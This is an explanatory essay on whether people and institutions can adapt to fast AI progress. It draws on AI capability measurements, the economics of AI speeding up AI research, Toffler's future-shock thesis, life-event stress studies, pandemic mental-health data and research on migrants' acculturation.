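# How quickly people and institutions can adapt to transformative AI

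## The question and the speed of AI change

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economic and social life at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic grant-maker whose 2016 definition also used the spread of farming as a comparison. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that forecasters often define it numerically, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The Industrial Revolution took several generations, but some people who build and study AI think a change of the same size could come within a decade or less. Whether people and their institutions could adapt that quickly is an open question.

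Adaptation here means changing habits, skills, norms or rules so that a person or institution can function well in new conditions. Individuals have to learn skills and drop expectations that no longer hold. Communities, from families to professions, have to agree again on shared norms, such as what counts as cheating or whose word to trust. Economies have to move workers and money to new uses, and governing institutions have to write and enforce rules. These changes happen at different speeds. Someone can learn a new program in an afternoon, while a statute may take years. The American writer Alvin Toffler argued in 1970 that people can absorb only so much change at once, and he coined the term "future shock" for what happens beyond that point.

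### Three speeds

People who argue about the pace of AI are often talking about different things. They may mean how fast the capabilities of AI systems improve, how fast companies release products, or how fast people change what they do. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists (usually inside the company that developed it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 could both be right.

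Releases are the easiest of these to see. Sarma and colleagues report that four leading developers released major new models between 17 November and 11 December 2025. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other. But release dates are a poor guide to when a capability first existed. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let only a handful of organisations use a model of its new "Mythos" class, because it judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, on 9 June, it released a version with added safeguards for general use under the name Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and Fable 5.2 in November.

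How fast people change what they do is harder to measure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, but someone can use a chatbot every week without changing how they work, study or vote.

The speed that matters depends on the harm. A model that can break into computer systems is a danger before most people have heard of it, so security measures have to keep pace with what models can do. Retraining schemes can instead follow how employers use AI, which gives them more time.

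### What the measurements of late 2026 capture

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model in November 2026. Fable 5.1, about ten weeks older, scored 17.9%.

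The share of self-contained projects that an AI can deliver to a professional standard has grown very fast. This is different from the share of jobs that AI can do, since most jobs also involve colleagues, changing instructions and responsibility for what happens afterwards. It also doesn't measure how many clients now hire an AI.

How fast AI appears to improve also depends on the test. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many disciplines, rose from 65.6% to 74.2%, a modest gain compared with the one on freelance projects between the same two models. When models already do well on a test, their scores have little room to rise, so a flattening curve may not mean that progress has slowed.

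METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures each task by how long skilled people need for it, which avoids a fixed ceiling. It calls the task length at which a model succeeds half the time the model's time horizon. In December 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task the best models could complete had been doubling about every four months. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

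*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including tasks that no human had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of growth on these tasks therefore looks fairly secure, but the claim that a given model can do "a five-hour task" looks much less so.

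The bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and models have improved faster at these than at judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

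Developers also track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It needs no test questions and has no obvious ceiling like an exam's top score. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. A model could therefore become far more useful with no change in its pretraining loss.

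The figures indicate that AI is improving rapidly at well-specified tasks, and that its ability on messy ones is lower and less certain. The work of programmers and social workers may therefore be changing at quite different speeds.

### When AI speeds up AI research

All of these trends could steepen if AI does more of the research that produces better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Writers use that term loosely, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prefer the stricter term "self-sustaining acceleration". It means that AI systems can make progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute (the computing power used to train a model).

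Their model is a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Working against the loop is the tendency of researchers to find the easy improvements first. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Write A for the efficiency of algorithms, Ȧ for the rate at which researchers improve it, and C for AI capability. Progress then accelerates by itself if

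ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The first term represents the effect of past discoveries on new ones, and the product represents the effect that runs through AI capability. If the sum is below one, each round of improvement leads to a proportionally smaller one, and growth slows unless someone adds more researchers or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model gains about 6.5 points when its algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. Assuming that research effort converts into efficiency one for one, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research sustains itself if those 6.5 points also raise research effort 2.7 times, or roughly 15% a point. They estimate the actual increase from reports by Anthropic's engineers, who said in spring 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points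 between early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was probably too high, so the true figure would be even lower, but they also think the increase per point has been rising.

That was in September 2026. Two months later, METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the preceding year as before, and that AI was probably now the main reason for the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide uncertainty range for the speedup, about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most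 informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for attributing the speedup to AI.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger speedup in researchers' work, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside computing power, so algorithmic research has to run perhaps two to three times as fast. That research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments does not jump, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Accounting for easy ideas running out sooner brings the figure to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of twelve times.

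A tenfold gain spread over the same 16 points would be about 14% a point, just under the threshold of roughly 15%. Anthropic may be further from the threshold than this suggests. Its internal models probably score higher on the index than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points, and labour is only part of research effort. Shortages of chips or data could also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in narrow, easily checked work than across the whole economy, so mathematics might speed up much more than hospitals and schools.

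### Constant delays and growing ones

Acceleration matters for adaptation because it can turn a constant delay into one that grows without limit. Suppose a regulator needs a year to study each generation of AI models and write rules for it. If a new generation arrives once a year, the rules are always one year late, and people can plan around that. If a new generation arrives every six months, and the regulator still takes a year for each and handles them one at a time, the rules for the first generation are a year late, those for the second a year and a half, and those for the eleventh six years.

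An institution falls further behind when new work arrives faster than it can finish old work. This can happen even to a quick institution, while a slow one can keep its delay constant if it has enough staff to study several generations of AI at once. In practice, regulators can also skip a generation that is already obsolete. But a self-sustaining acceleration would eventually overtake any fixed capacity.

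Even a constant delay matters more when the technology grows by doubling. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, rules based on year-old evidence suit systems that could handle tasks only one-eighth as long as today's can. If it doubles every two months, the fraction is one sixty-fourth. The *International AI Safety Report* had a mild version of this problem. It first appeared in January 2025 and was meant to be annual, but it needed updates in October and November because capabilities had advanced.

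### Speed, loss and control

Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that the costs of transition rise with the speed of technological change. They argue that a self-sustaining acceleration could compress generations of progress into a short period. Labour markets would have to restructure in less time, regulators and courts might fall behind, and developers would have less time to put safeguards in place. This is a judgement that doesn't follow from their equations, which don't include transition costs. Their only historical example is the "China Shock", the loss of American manufacturing jobs after imports from China surged in the 2000s, and they say only that some economists blame the speed of that shock.

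The example shows why the question is hard. The imports came quickly, but many of the affected towns also lost their main employers, and their residents had little say in what happened. Any of these could explain the damage, and each would lead to different expectations about other cases.

If speed does the harm, then the same change spread over more years should hurt less, and even a welcome change should hurt if it comes fast enough. If the size of the loss does it, harm should follow what people lose (income, land, status, a language, a way of life), whether they lose it in two years or in forty. If lack of control does it, a change that outsiders impose should hurt more than the same change when people choose it and can adjust or stop it. The explanations part company in cases like these:

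| Kind of change | If speed does the harm | If loss does the harm | If lack of control does the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, chosen, little lost | Serious harm | Little harm | Little harm |
| Fast, imposed, little lost | Serious harm | Little harm | Serious harm |
| Slow, imposed, much lost | Little harm | Serious harm | Serious harm |
| Slow, chosen, much lost | Little harm | Serious harm | Little harm |

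Such clean cases are rare in history, because conquest, forced resettlement and industrial collapse tend to combine speed, heavy losses and a lack of choice. The causes can also reinforce one another. A worker can retire from a trade that disappears over thirty years, but loses a livelihood if it disappears in three. A town has less control over a plan if it has a month to respond rather than five years. Speed may therefore do much of its damage by increasing losses and removing choices. If so, compensation or a real say in the change could prevent some of the harm without slowing the change. If pace is harmful in itself, as Toffler believed, those remedies would not be enough.

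## The future-shock hypothesis and its tests

Toffler argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that the speed of change can harm people regardless of what is changing. He complained that researchers studied the direction of social change but neglected its speed. He thought scientists could find out how much change people can absorb, and that life in rich countries was already pushing large numbers of people past that limit. Future shock was his term for the resulting physical and psychological distress, which he called a disease, though he conceded that no medical index listed it. He did not oppose technology, and he thought some people thrive on rapid change, but he wanted societies to adopt new technologies selectively and under control.

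### The adaptive range

Toffler took the idea of an "adaptive range" from research on stimulation. People and animals cope well when their surroundings supply a moderate amount of novelty, and badly when they supply too little or too much. The evidence about too little novelty was fairly good. Men at isolated Antarctic stations performed worse than usual, as did volunteers whom psychologists had cut off from normal sights and sounds. Toffler admitted that he had less direct evidence about the effects of too much novelty, which his theory depended on.

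Toffler's account of the body starts with what he called the orientation response. The brain keeps a model of familiar surroundings, and when something doesn't match it, the pupils widen, the muscles tense and the heart rate changes. If the demand continues, the pituitary gland releases a hormone that makes the adrenal glands produce corticosteroids, which raise blood pressure and free stored energy. These reactions are useful, but he believed each one also causes a little wear, which builds up if they come too often.

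Pleasant events trigger the same physical response. Lennart Levi, a stress researcher in Stockholm, showed films to a group of female office workers on four successive nights and measured their output of adrenalin and related hormones. Output fell during a bland travel film and rose during a war film, a thriller and a comedy. Toffler thought this helped explain why even welcome change would do some harm. However, Levi measured only short-term arousal, which does not show that such change causes illness.

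Toffler expected mental overload at three levels: the senses, thinking and decisions. When the senses take in too much disorganised information, people form a distorted picture of what is happening. To illustrate the limits of thinking, he described a factory worker who has to press a button whenever a red block passes on a conveyor belt. His mind wanders if the belt runs too slowly, and he misses blocks if it runs too fast. If he has to look for a pattern of colours and then choose among several buttons, he starts to fail at a lower speed. In laboratory tests of this kind, people had a top speed for every task, often set by the mind rather than the muscles.

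Most decisions take little effort because they are habits. A commuter boards the 8:05 without thinking, but has to think hard about whether to accept a new job. Novelty turns habitual decisions back into deliberate ones, which take longer, while faster change leaves less time for each. People also take longer to choose when they have more options. A regulator faces the same problem when new AI models arrive faster than it can study them.

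Toffler used the experiences of soldiers, disaster victims and travellers to show what happens beyond the limit. A soldier fighting behind Japanese lines in Burma fell asleep under machine-gun fire, which investigators attributed to overpowering apathy as well as fatigue. After a tornado devastated Waco, Texas, in 1953, a girl climbed into a wrecked music shop through its broken window, calmly bought a record and climbed out again. Travellers in a strange culture can become anxious and withdrawn even when they are safe, because their habits no longer work. In all three groups he saw confusion, then fatigue and irritability, and finally withdrawal.

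The resemblance is weak evidence that rapid change does harm. The soldier was in constant danger of death, and many people in Waco had lost their homes, which could explain their condition even if speed did no harm. The traveller is a better example, but he is troubled by novelty rather than speed, since the society he is visiting may hardly be changing. Toffler also chose people who had broken down, so his examples don't show how many others coped with the same experiences.

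Another weakness of the theory is that almost any behaviour could confirm it. Toffler's list of symptoms included anxiety, apathy, violence, drug use, mysticism and political nostalgia, and he counted as victims even people who denied that much was changing. To test the theory, researchers needed a measure of how much change a person had been through and an outcome that a doctor could record.

### Adding up a year of change

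In 1967 the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published a scale that seemed to provide a way to measure how much change a person had been through. Their Social Readjustment Rating Scale lists 43 events, from the death of a spouse to a traffic ticket. Wallace, Cooper and colleagues (2023) report in *The social readjustment rating scale* that Holmes and Rahe asked 394 people to rate how much readjustment each event requires, whether or not it is welcome, compared with marriage, which was set at 500. They then averaged the ratings and divided by ten to give each event a value in "life change units". A person's score is the total for all the events in a given period, often the past year.

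The table gives scores for two invented people. Wallace and colleagues got the newer weights by asking 540 adults, most of them British, to rate the events again.

| Events in the year | Score with the 1967 weights | Score with the 2023 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage, pregnancy, outstanding personal achievement, change of residence, vacation | 50 + 40 + 28 + 20 + 13 = 151 | 50.0 + 64.7 + 30.9 + 42.7 + 20.1 = 208.4 |
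| Marital separation, loss of job, major change in financial state | 65 + 47 + 38 = 150 | 66.9 + 61.0 + 52.0 = 179.9 |

With the original weights, the two people have been through almost the same amount of change. With the newer weights, the happy year required more readjustment. This is reasonable, since moving house and expecting a child take a lot of readjustment. But if change itself makes people ill, the newlywed should be at least as likely to fall ill as the person who has lost a partner and a job.

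Popular versions of the scale use the score to predict illness. Utah Valley University's *holmes rahe scale* puts the chance of illness in the near future at about 30% for people with fewer than 150 points, 50% for those with 150 to 299 and 80% for those with 300 or more. An early study by Rahe produced lower figures. He scored 88 physicians and asked about their health nine months later. According to Johnson and Sarason (1978), in *Recent Developments in Research on Life Stress*, roughly half of those with at least 250 points reported some change in health, compared with 8 of the 32 with between 150 and 250 and one of the 11 with fewer than 150. Risk rises steadily with the score in both sets of figures, but three broad bands would probably hide any sharp limit of the kind Toffler had in mind.

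He gave the most weight to a study of Navy crews. In August 1967 Rahe and a colleague, Ransom Arthur, gave a questionnaire about the past year to 3,000 men on three cruisers that were about to spend six months at sea. The design was good for its time because the men answered before the voyage, so later illness could not bias their memories, and the ships kept exact medical records. The 10% of men with the most life change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% with the least.

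Comparing the two extremes can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose that life change scores follow a bell curve, that average illness rises with them in a straight line, and that the standard deviation of illness (the typical spread between men) equals its mean. The top tenth then lie on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for life change, and the bottom tenth as far below it. If r is the correlation between life change and illness, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one, the ratio between the two groups is

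(1 + 1.75r) / (1 − 1.75r)

A ratio of 1.5 needs a correlation of only about .11, and a ratio of 2 needs about .19.

Toffler wrote that life change was associated with illness whether or not people controlled the changes or disliked them. The Navy study couldn't show this, because its questionnaire didn't ask the men which changes they regarded as good or bad. Several items, such as the death of a wife or trouble with the law, were plainly unwelcome, and these might account for the whole result. Toffler even applied his idea to bereavement. British researchers had found that the death rate of widowers rose by about 40% in the first six months of widowhood, and he suggested that the cause might be the many changes a death forces on the survivor rather than grief itself.

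### Welcome and unwelcome change

Vinokur and Selzer (1975) used a modified version of the Holmes–Rahe checklist that scored desirable and undesirable events separately. People who had been through more undesirable events reported more tension, depression, anxiety, paranoid thinking and suicidal tendencies, as well as more drinking and traffic accidents. Desirable events showed no such pattern. Vinokur and Selzer concluded that the desirability of events, rather than the amount of change they brought, explained the distress.

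Johnson and Sarason, who worked at the same university as Holmes, helped develop a questionnaire called the Life Experiences Survey. It lists 57 events and lets people rate what each one meant to them, from −3 (extremely negative) to +3 (extremely positive). Researchers then add up the positive and negative ratings separately. A teenager can therefore rate a pregnancy as negative and a couple who have waited ten years for one can rate it as positive, whereas the Holmes–Rahe scale gives both the same points.

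In a study of 69 female students, depression had a correlation of .37 with negative change and .02 with positive change. Adding the two kinds of change together lowered the correlation to .24. With the Holmes–Rahe points it was .17, too low to rule out chance in a group of that size. Students who came to a university counselling centre had experienced more negative change than other students, but no more positive change. Across all their studies, Johnson and Sarason never found that both kinds of change correlated with the same problem in the same direction.

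The weights mattered little. A plain count of negative events predicted distress as well as the sum of people's own ratings did, and Vinokur and Selzer had found that life change units did no better than a count. If distress rose with the amount of readjustment, the weights should have improved the prediction. Rahe suggested that weights may matter mainly among people who have been through many major upheavals, and the students in these samples had been through few.

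Welcome change may still do some harm, although the idea that it does as much as unwelcome change has little support. The positive scores were unstable. When students filled in the questionnaire again five or six weeks later, their positive scores from the two occasions correlated at .19 in one group and .53 in another, compared with .56 and .88 for negative scores. Some of this may reflect good things that happened in between, but a measure that shifts so much is unlikely to predict anything well. Wallace and colleagues also cite research by Scully and colleagues in which the full list of events explained more of people's stress symptoms than the undesirable events alone. In that research, however, seven university staff and students decided which events were undesirable, so a divorce counted the same whether or not the person welcomed it.

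Toffler was probably wrong about control as well. Johnson and Sarason tested whether students thought their lives depended on their own actions or on luck, fate and powerful people. Negative change was associated with anxiety and depression only among students who felt they had little control. The test measures general outlook, though, and students who had been through a bad year may have concluded from it that they controlled very little. Support from others made a difference too. In an earlier study of pregnant women with high life change scores, those with little support had three times as many complications as those with plenty.

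Another of their findings is more consistent with Toffler, who wrote that the best mix of novelty and routine differs from person to person. In two studies, negative change was correlated with distress among students who preferred a quiet life, but not among those who sought stimulation.

The Navy researchers themselves moved away from the simple version. Rahe and Arthur (1978), in *Life Change and Illness Studies*, called the early explanations simplistic and pointed out that about 30% of the people with very high scores in the first studies had not become ill in the following year. They proposed a chain of steps between an event and an illness, including how people see the event, defend themselves against it psychologically and cope with the bodily reaction. On this view, the same event can be serious for one person and minor for another.

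### How strong the link is

By 2010, researchers had largely stopped counting positive events, and "stressful life events" had come to mean negative ones. Thoits (2010) reviewed four decades of this work in *Stress and Health*. The number of negative events correlated with distress at .10 to .35, so it accounted for only 1 to 12% of the variance in distress.

If bad events and distress have a correlation of .3, a straight-line prediction from the number of bad events accounts for 9% (.3 squared) of the variance in distress, which is a measure of how much people differ from the average. The other 91% comes from everything else, including measurement error. Predicting each person's distress from their number of bad events alone would give errors only about 5% smaller than guessing the average for everybody. If both measures follow bell curves, about 60% of the people with more bad events than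 the median also have more distress than the median, compared with 50% by chance.

A weak correlation is of little use for predicting who will become distressed, but it may still matter in a large population. Among the cruiser crews, for example, a correlation below .2 could go with twice as much illness at one extreme as at the other.

A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. One critic argued that as many as 29 of the 42 events on the original questionnaire could be symptoms or results of illness, such as changes in sleep or trouble with the boss. Poverty might also cause both more bad events and worse health. To test whether the events or the illness came first, Johnson and Sarason assessed 42 students twice, seven months apart. Negative change at the start was correlated with later physical symptoms, but symptoms at the start were not correlated with later negative change. This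 is consistent with bad events causing illness, but the group was very small and the students reported their own health. According to Thoits, the larger body of research shows unequivocally that people who experience more negative events are more likely to become ill or distressed afterwards.

Lasting difficulties appear to matter more to mental health than events do. Thoits reports that chronic strains, such as a shortage of money, a dangerous neighbourhood or the care of a frail parent, correlated with mental health problems at .35 to .46, compared with .12 to .30 for events in the same line of research. Strains, events and past traumas together explained 25 to 40% of the variance in distress. This is awkward for a theory about the speed of change, because someone who can't pay the bills for the tenth year in a row is distressed by a situation that isn't changing. A sudden event can still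 start such a strain, as when losing a job leads to money trouble and then marital trouble.

None of these studies isolates speed. A one-year checklist can't separate the amount of change from its pace, because a person with six bad events has had both more change and faster change than a person with two. A clean test would compare people who had six events in one year with people who had the same six over six years. Scully and colleagues found that events in the past twelve months predicted symptoms better than events over a whole lifetime, so the effects probably fade.

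If the distress from bad events fades, spacing the events out should lower its peak. Suppose that each event adds one unit of distress, and that half of what remains disappears every six months. Six events at once produce a peak of six units, while one event a year produces a peak of about 1.3. The total distress over the years is the same in both cases if each event hurts equally regardless of what else is happening. Spacing events out reduces the total only if they hurt more when they arrive together. Toffler's limit on adaptation amounts to a claim that they do. The correlations in this research describe straight-line relationships, so they can neither confirm nor refute that claim.

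### The pandemic as a test

In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools, workplaces and borders within a few weeks. Few other events have changed daily life so suddenly for so many people, so if there is a general limit on how fast people can adapt, it should have shown up then. In March 2022 the World Health Organization reported that anxiety and depression had become 25% more common worldwide in the first year of the pandemic.

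Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of mental health symptoms before and during the covid-19 pandemic*, combined studies of 134 cohorts that had measured mental health both before and during the pandemic, and reached a much less alarming conclusion. In the general population, they found no clear change in overall mental health or anxiety. Depression worsened by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Among women, all three measures worsened by about 0.2 standard deviations.

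The two results conflict less than they appear to. The World Health Organization's figure covers only people whose symptoms are severe enough to count as a disorder, whereas Sun and colleagues looked at average symptoms. A small rise in the average can move many people past that threshold. If 4% of a population has a disorder and everyone's symptoms worsen by 0.12 standard deviations, the proportion with a disorder rises to about 5.1%, an increase of more than a quarter.

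The 25% figure came from a statistical model that used infection rates and restrictions on movement to fill gaps in the survey data. The before-and-after measurements are more direct, but most came from high-income countries, so they are a poor guide to what happened elsewhere.

A very sudden change therefore did little measurable harm to the average person in those countries, and not all of that harm can be attributed to speed, because the pandemic also brought bereavement, isolation and lost income. This result is hard to reconcile with the mass breakdown that Toffler feared. But people generally expected the restrictions to end and could see that everyone around them was in a similar position, and many governments replaced part of their lost wages. Workers whose occupation disappears permanently while other people's incomes rise would have none of these comforts unless someone arranged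 them.

### Worry about AI and harm from it

The evidence that people worry about the pace of AI is much better than the evidence that the pace has hurt them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a survey of American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

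These are opinions about where society is heading, and people can hold them without being distressed. Speed itself may also not be the concern, since someone may answer "too fast" because they fear losing a job or want regulation to come first. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the highway day and night. He was worried about a loss that had not yet happened to him. Such worry may itself be stressful, but life-event checklists miss it because they do not record what people expect to happen, as Rahe and Arthur point out.

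To find out whether AI causes harm, researchers need to know how the same people would have fared without it. Giuntella, Konig and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, tried to estimate this from a German survey that followed workers between 2000 and 2020. They used difference-in-differences to compare workers in occupations that AI could affect with workers in other occupations. If satisfaction fell by 0.3 points among the exposed workers and by 0.2 among the others, for example, the estimated effect of AI would be a fall of 0.1 points. This estimate is valid only if satisfaction would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI. The two groups had followed parallel trends before AI became widely available, which makes this assumption more plausible.

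Giuntella and colleagues found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health. If anything, the exposed workers' health improved slightly, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence and Workers’ Well-Being* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2023), found that after 2015 exposed workers became less satisfied with their lives and jobs and more worried about their job security. Because the wellbeing results changed between versions, they are not very secure. But neither version found damage to mental health, and the earlier one suggests that people can worry more about their work for years without becoming ill.

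Comparisons between occupations can mislead because jobs differ in many ways besides AI exposure. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) finds that, across 754 occupations, those with more exposure to AI tend to have less dull, dirty or dangerous working conditions. This holds even within broad occupational families, though the association is weaker there. A simple comparison of exposed and unexposed workers would therefore attribute the comforts of office work to AI. The German study avoids the simplest form of this mistake by looking at changes over time, but its results could still be biased if conditions in the two kinds of job were changing at different rates for reasons unrelated to AI.

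A bigger limitation is that the German data end in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. Workers then might have used translation software or automated scheduling, but they had no agents that could deliver a freelancer's whole project. The study's findings are reassuring about the slow spread of early AI, but they don't establish what happens when much more capable systems arrive quickly.

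How employers use AI may matter as much as how quickly they introduce it. *From Automation to Augmentation*, a 2026 framework for designing workplaces around AI, draws on a review of 120 papers, 87 of which deal with wellbeing. AI can relieve workers of routine tasks and give them new abilities, but it can also cause information overload, job insecurity and anxiety about surveillance. The framework's main example is a monitoring tool, whose risks depend on whether managers use it to watch workers or workers use it to improve their own performance. This fits the earlier findings about control. A direct test would introduce the same tool at the same speed in two workplaces, but let workers decide how to use it in only one.

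If AI eliminates jobs altogether, research on unemployment is probably a better guide than studies of people who are still working. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) distinguishes daily mood from life satisfaction. Mood may not worsen after a job loss, because people exchange unpleasant tasks for leisure. But life satisfaction tends to fall, and mental and physical health can suffer for years. Surveys that measure only how displaced workers felt yesterday could therefore miss most of the harm.

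## Acculturative stress and recovery

People who move to another country often have to change their language, job and daily habits within weeks. Psychologists have followed some of them from before they left until long after they arrived, which makes migration a better test of rapid change than a count of a year's life events. Toffler borrowed the idea of culture shock from this field, but many researchers have since dropped the term because it suggests the experience can only be bad. They prefer "acculturation", which means the changes that follow when people of different cultures come into continuous contact. Acculturative stress is a decline in mental, physical or social health that researchers can trace to acculturation.

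### Berry's model

The psychologist John Berry (1997), in *Immigration, Acculturation, and Adaptation*, divides acculturation into five steps. Imagine a nurse who moves abroad and finds that hospitals there don't accept her diploma. First, contact with the new society places a demand on her. Second, she judges whether the demand is harmless, an opportunity or a threat. Third, she copes by tackling the problem (perhaps by sitting a local exam), managing her feelings about it or avoiding it. Fourth, whatever she can't resolve causes stress, such as anxiety or poor sleep. The fifth step is longer-term adaptation, the fairly stable way of life she eventually reaches.

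Berry counts bad outcomes as adaptation too, so in his usage the nurse may end up "poorly adapted". He also distinguishes psychological adaptation, which covers wellbeing and a clear sense of identity, from sociocultural adaptation, the ability to manage daily life. The two correlate at only about .4 to .5, so the nurse could speak the language well and know how everything works but be miserable. Practical skills tend to improve steadily, while psychological problems often increase soon after contact and then decline.

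Much depends on how a person appraises the change. If she sees no serious problem, she picks up new habits and drops old ones without much trouble. If she sees a problem she can overcome, she may go through a period of acculturative stress. If the problem overwhelms her, she may develop clinical depression or severe anxiety. Berry writes that a change can exceed a person's capacity to cope because of its "magnitude, speed, or some other aspect", which is consistent with Toffler's idea but doesn't test it. He concludes that most people adapt fairly well.

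The model also shows where individual effort stops helping. If the hospitals reject all foreign diplomas, the nurse can't solve her problem by studying harder.

Berry distinguishes four acculturation strategies by whether members of a minority choose to keep their heritage culture and whether they choose to take part in the wider society.

| | Takes part in the wider society | Stays apart from it |
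|---|---|---|
| Keeps the heritage culture | Integration | Separation |
| Gives up the heritage culture | Assimilation | Marginalisation |

"Strategy" is a slightly misleading word, because the majority can restrict the choice. Berry calls it segregation when the majority forces a minority to live apart. He thinks people rarely choose marginalisation, and usually become marginalised after a society has pressed them to give up their culture and then excluded them anyway. Integration also requires the majority to tolerate cultural differences and adapt its schools and health services.

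### Chosen and forced contact

*Comparative Studies of Acculturative Stress* (Berry, Kim, Minde and Mok, 1987) combined data on 1,197 people in Canada who had all answered the same short checklist of bodily and psychological symptoms. The table shows the stress level of each of the five groups, along with two of the features Berry uses to classify them.

| Group | Chose the contact? | Moved to a new society? | Stress |
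|---|---|---|---|
| Native peoples | No | No | High |
| Refugees | No | Yes | High |
| Sojourners, such as foreign students | Yes | Yes, for a time | Intermediate |
| Immigrants | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Established ethnic groups | Largely | No | Low |

Choice fits this ranking better than moving or speed does, because both groups that had not sought the contact had high stress. Moving can't explain the ranking, since the two groups that had stayed where they were are at opposite ends of it. Speed doesn't explain it well either, since a refugee and an immigrant may both move to a new society in a single day, yet the refugees reported more stress.

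But these groups differed in much more than choice. Many refugees had escaped war or persecution and had lost relatives, homes and savings. Native peoples had lost land and authority over their own affairs, and many lived in poverty. Canada had selected many of its immigrants for their education and skills, and Berry finds that education consistently goes with lower stress. Lack of control and heavy loss therefore occurred together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to stress. The data also came from separate studies, and people from different cultures may report symptoms differently.

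Choosing to move is not enough to prevent problems. Berry cites a 1988 study by Kim in which migrants with strong reasons to leave their old country had more psychological problems, as expected, but those with a strong attraction to the new country had almost as many. He suspects their hopes were too high. Moving in itself does not seem to do lasting damage, however. *Acculturative stress among young immigrants in Norway* (Sam and Berry, 1995) studied 568 people aged 10 to 17 from Third World families and found that their mental health was not related to whether they had migrated or been born in Norway.

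### How long adjustment takes

An older theory held that newcomers pass through a fixed series of stages. The anthropologist Kalervo Oberg described a honeymoon of excitement, then a crisis in which the newcomer becomes hostile to the host culture, then recovery and full adjustment. Wellbeing would therefore follow a U-shaped curve over time. A 1982 review that Berry quotes called the support for this curve "weak, inconclusive and overgeneralized".

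Demes and Geeraert (2015), in *The Highs and Lows of a Cultural Transition*, describe earlier studies with conflicting findings about when newcomers struggle most. Ward and colleagues (1998) found that Japanese students in New Zealand had the most depression and social difficulty 24 hours after they arrived. Both had dropped steeply by four months and then levelled off. International students at an American university instead reported the most strain about three months into their stay, with less at the start and at six months.

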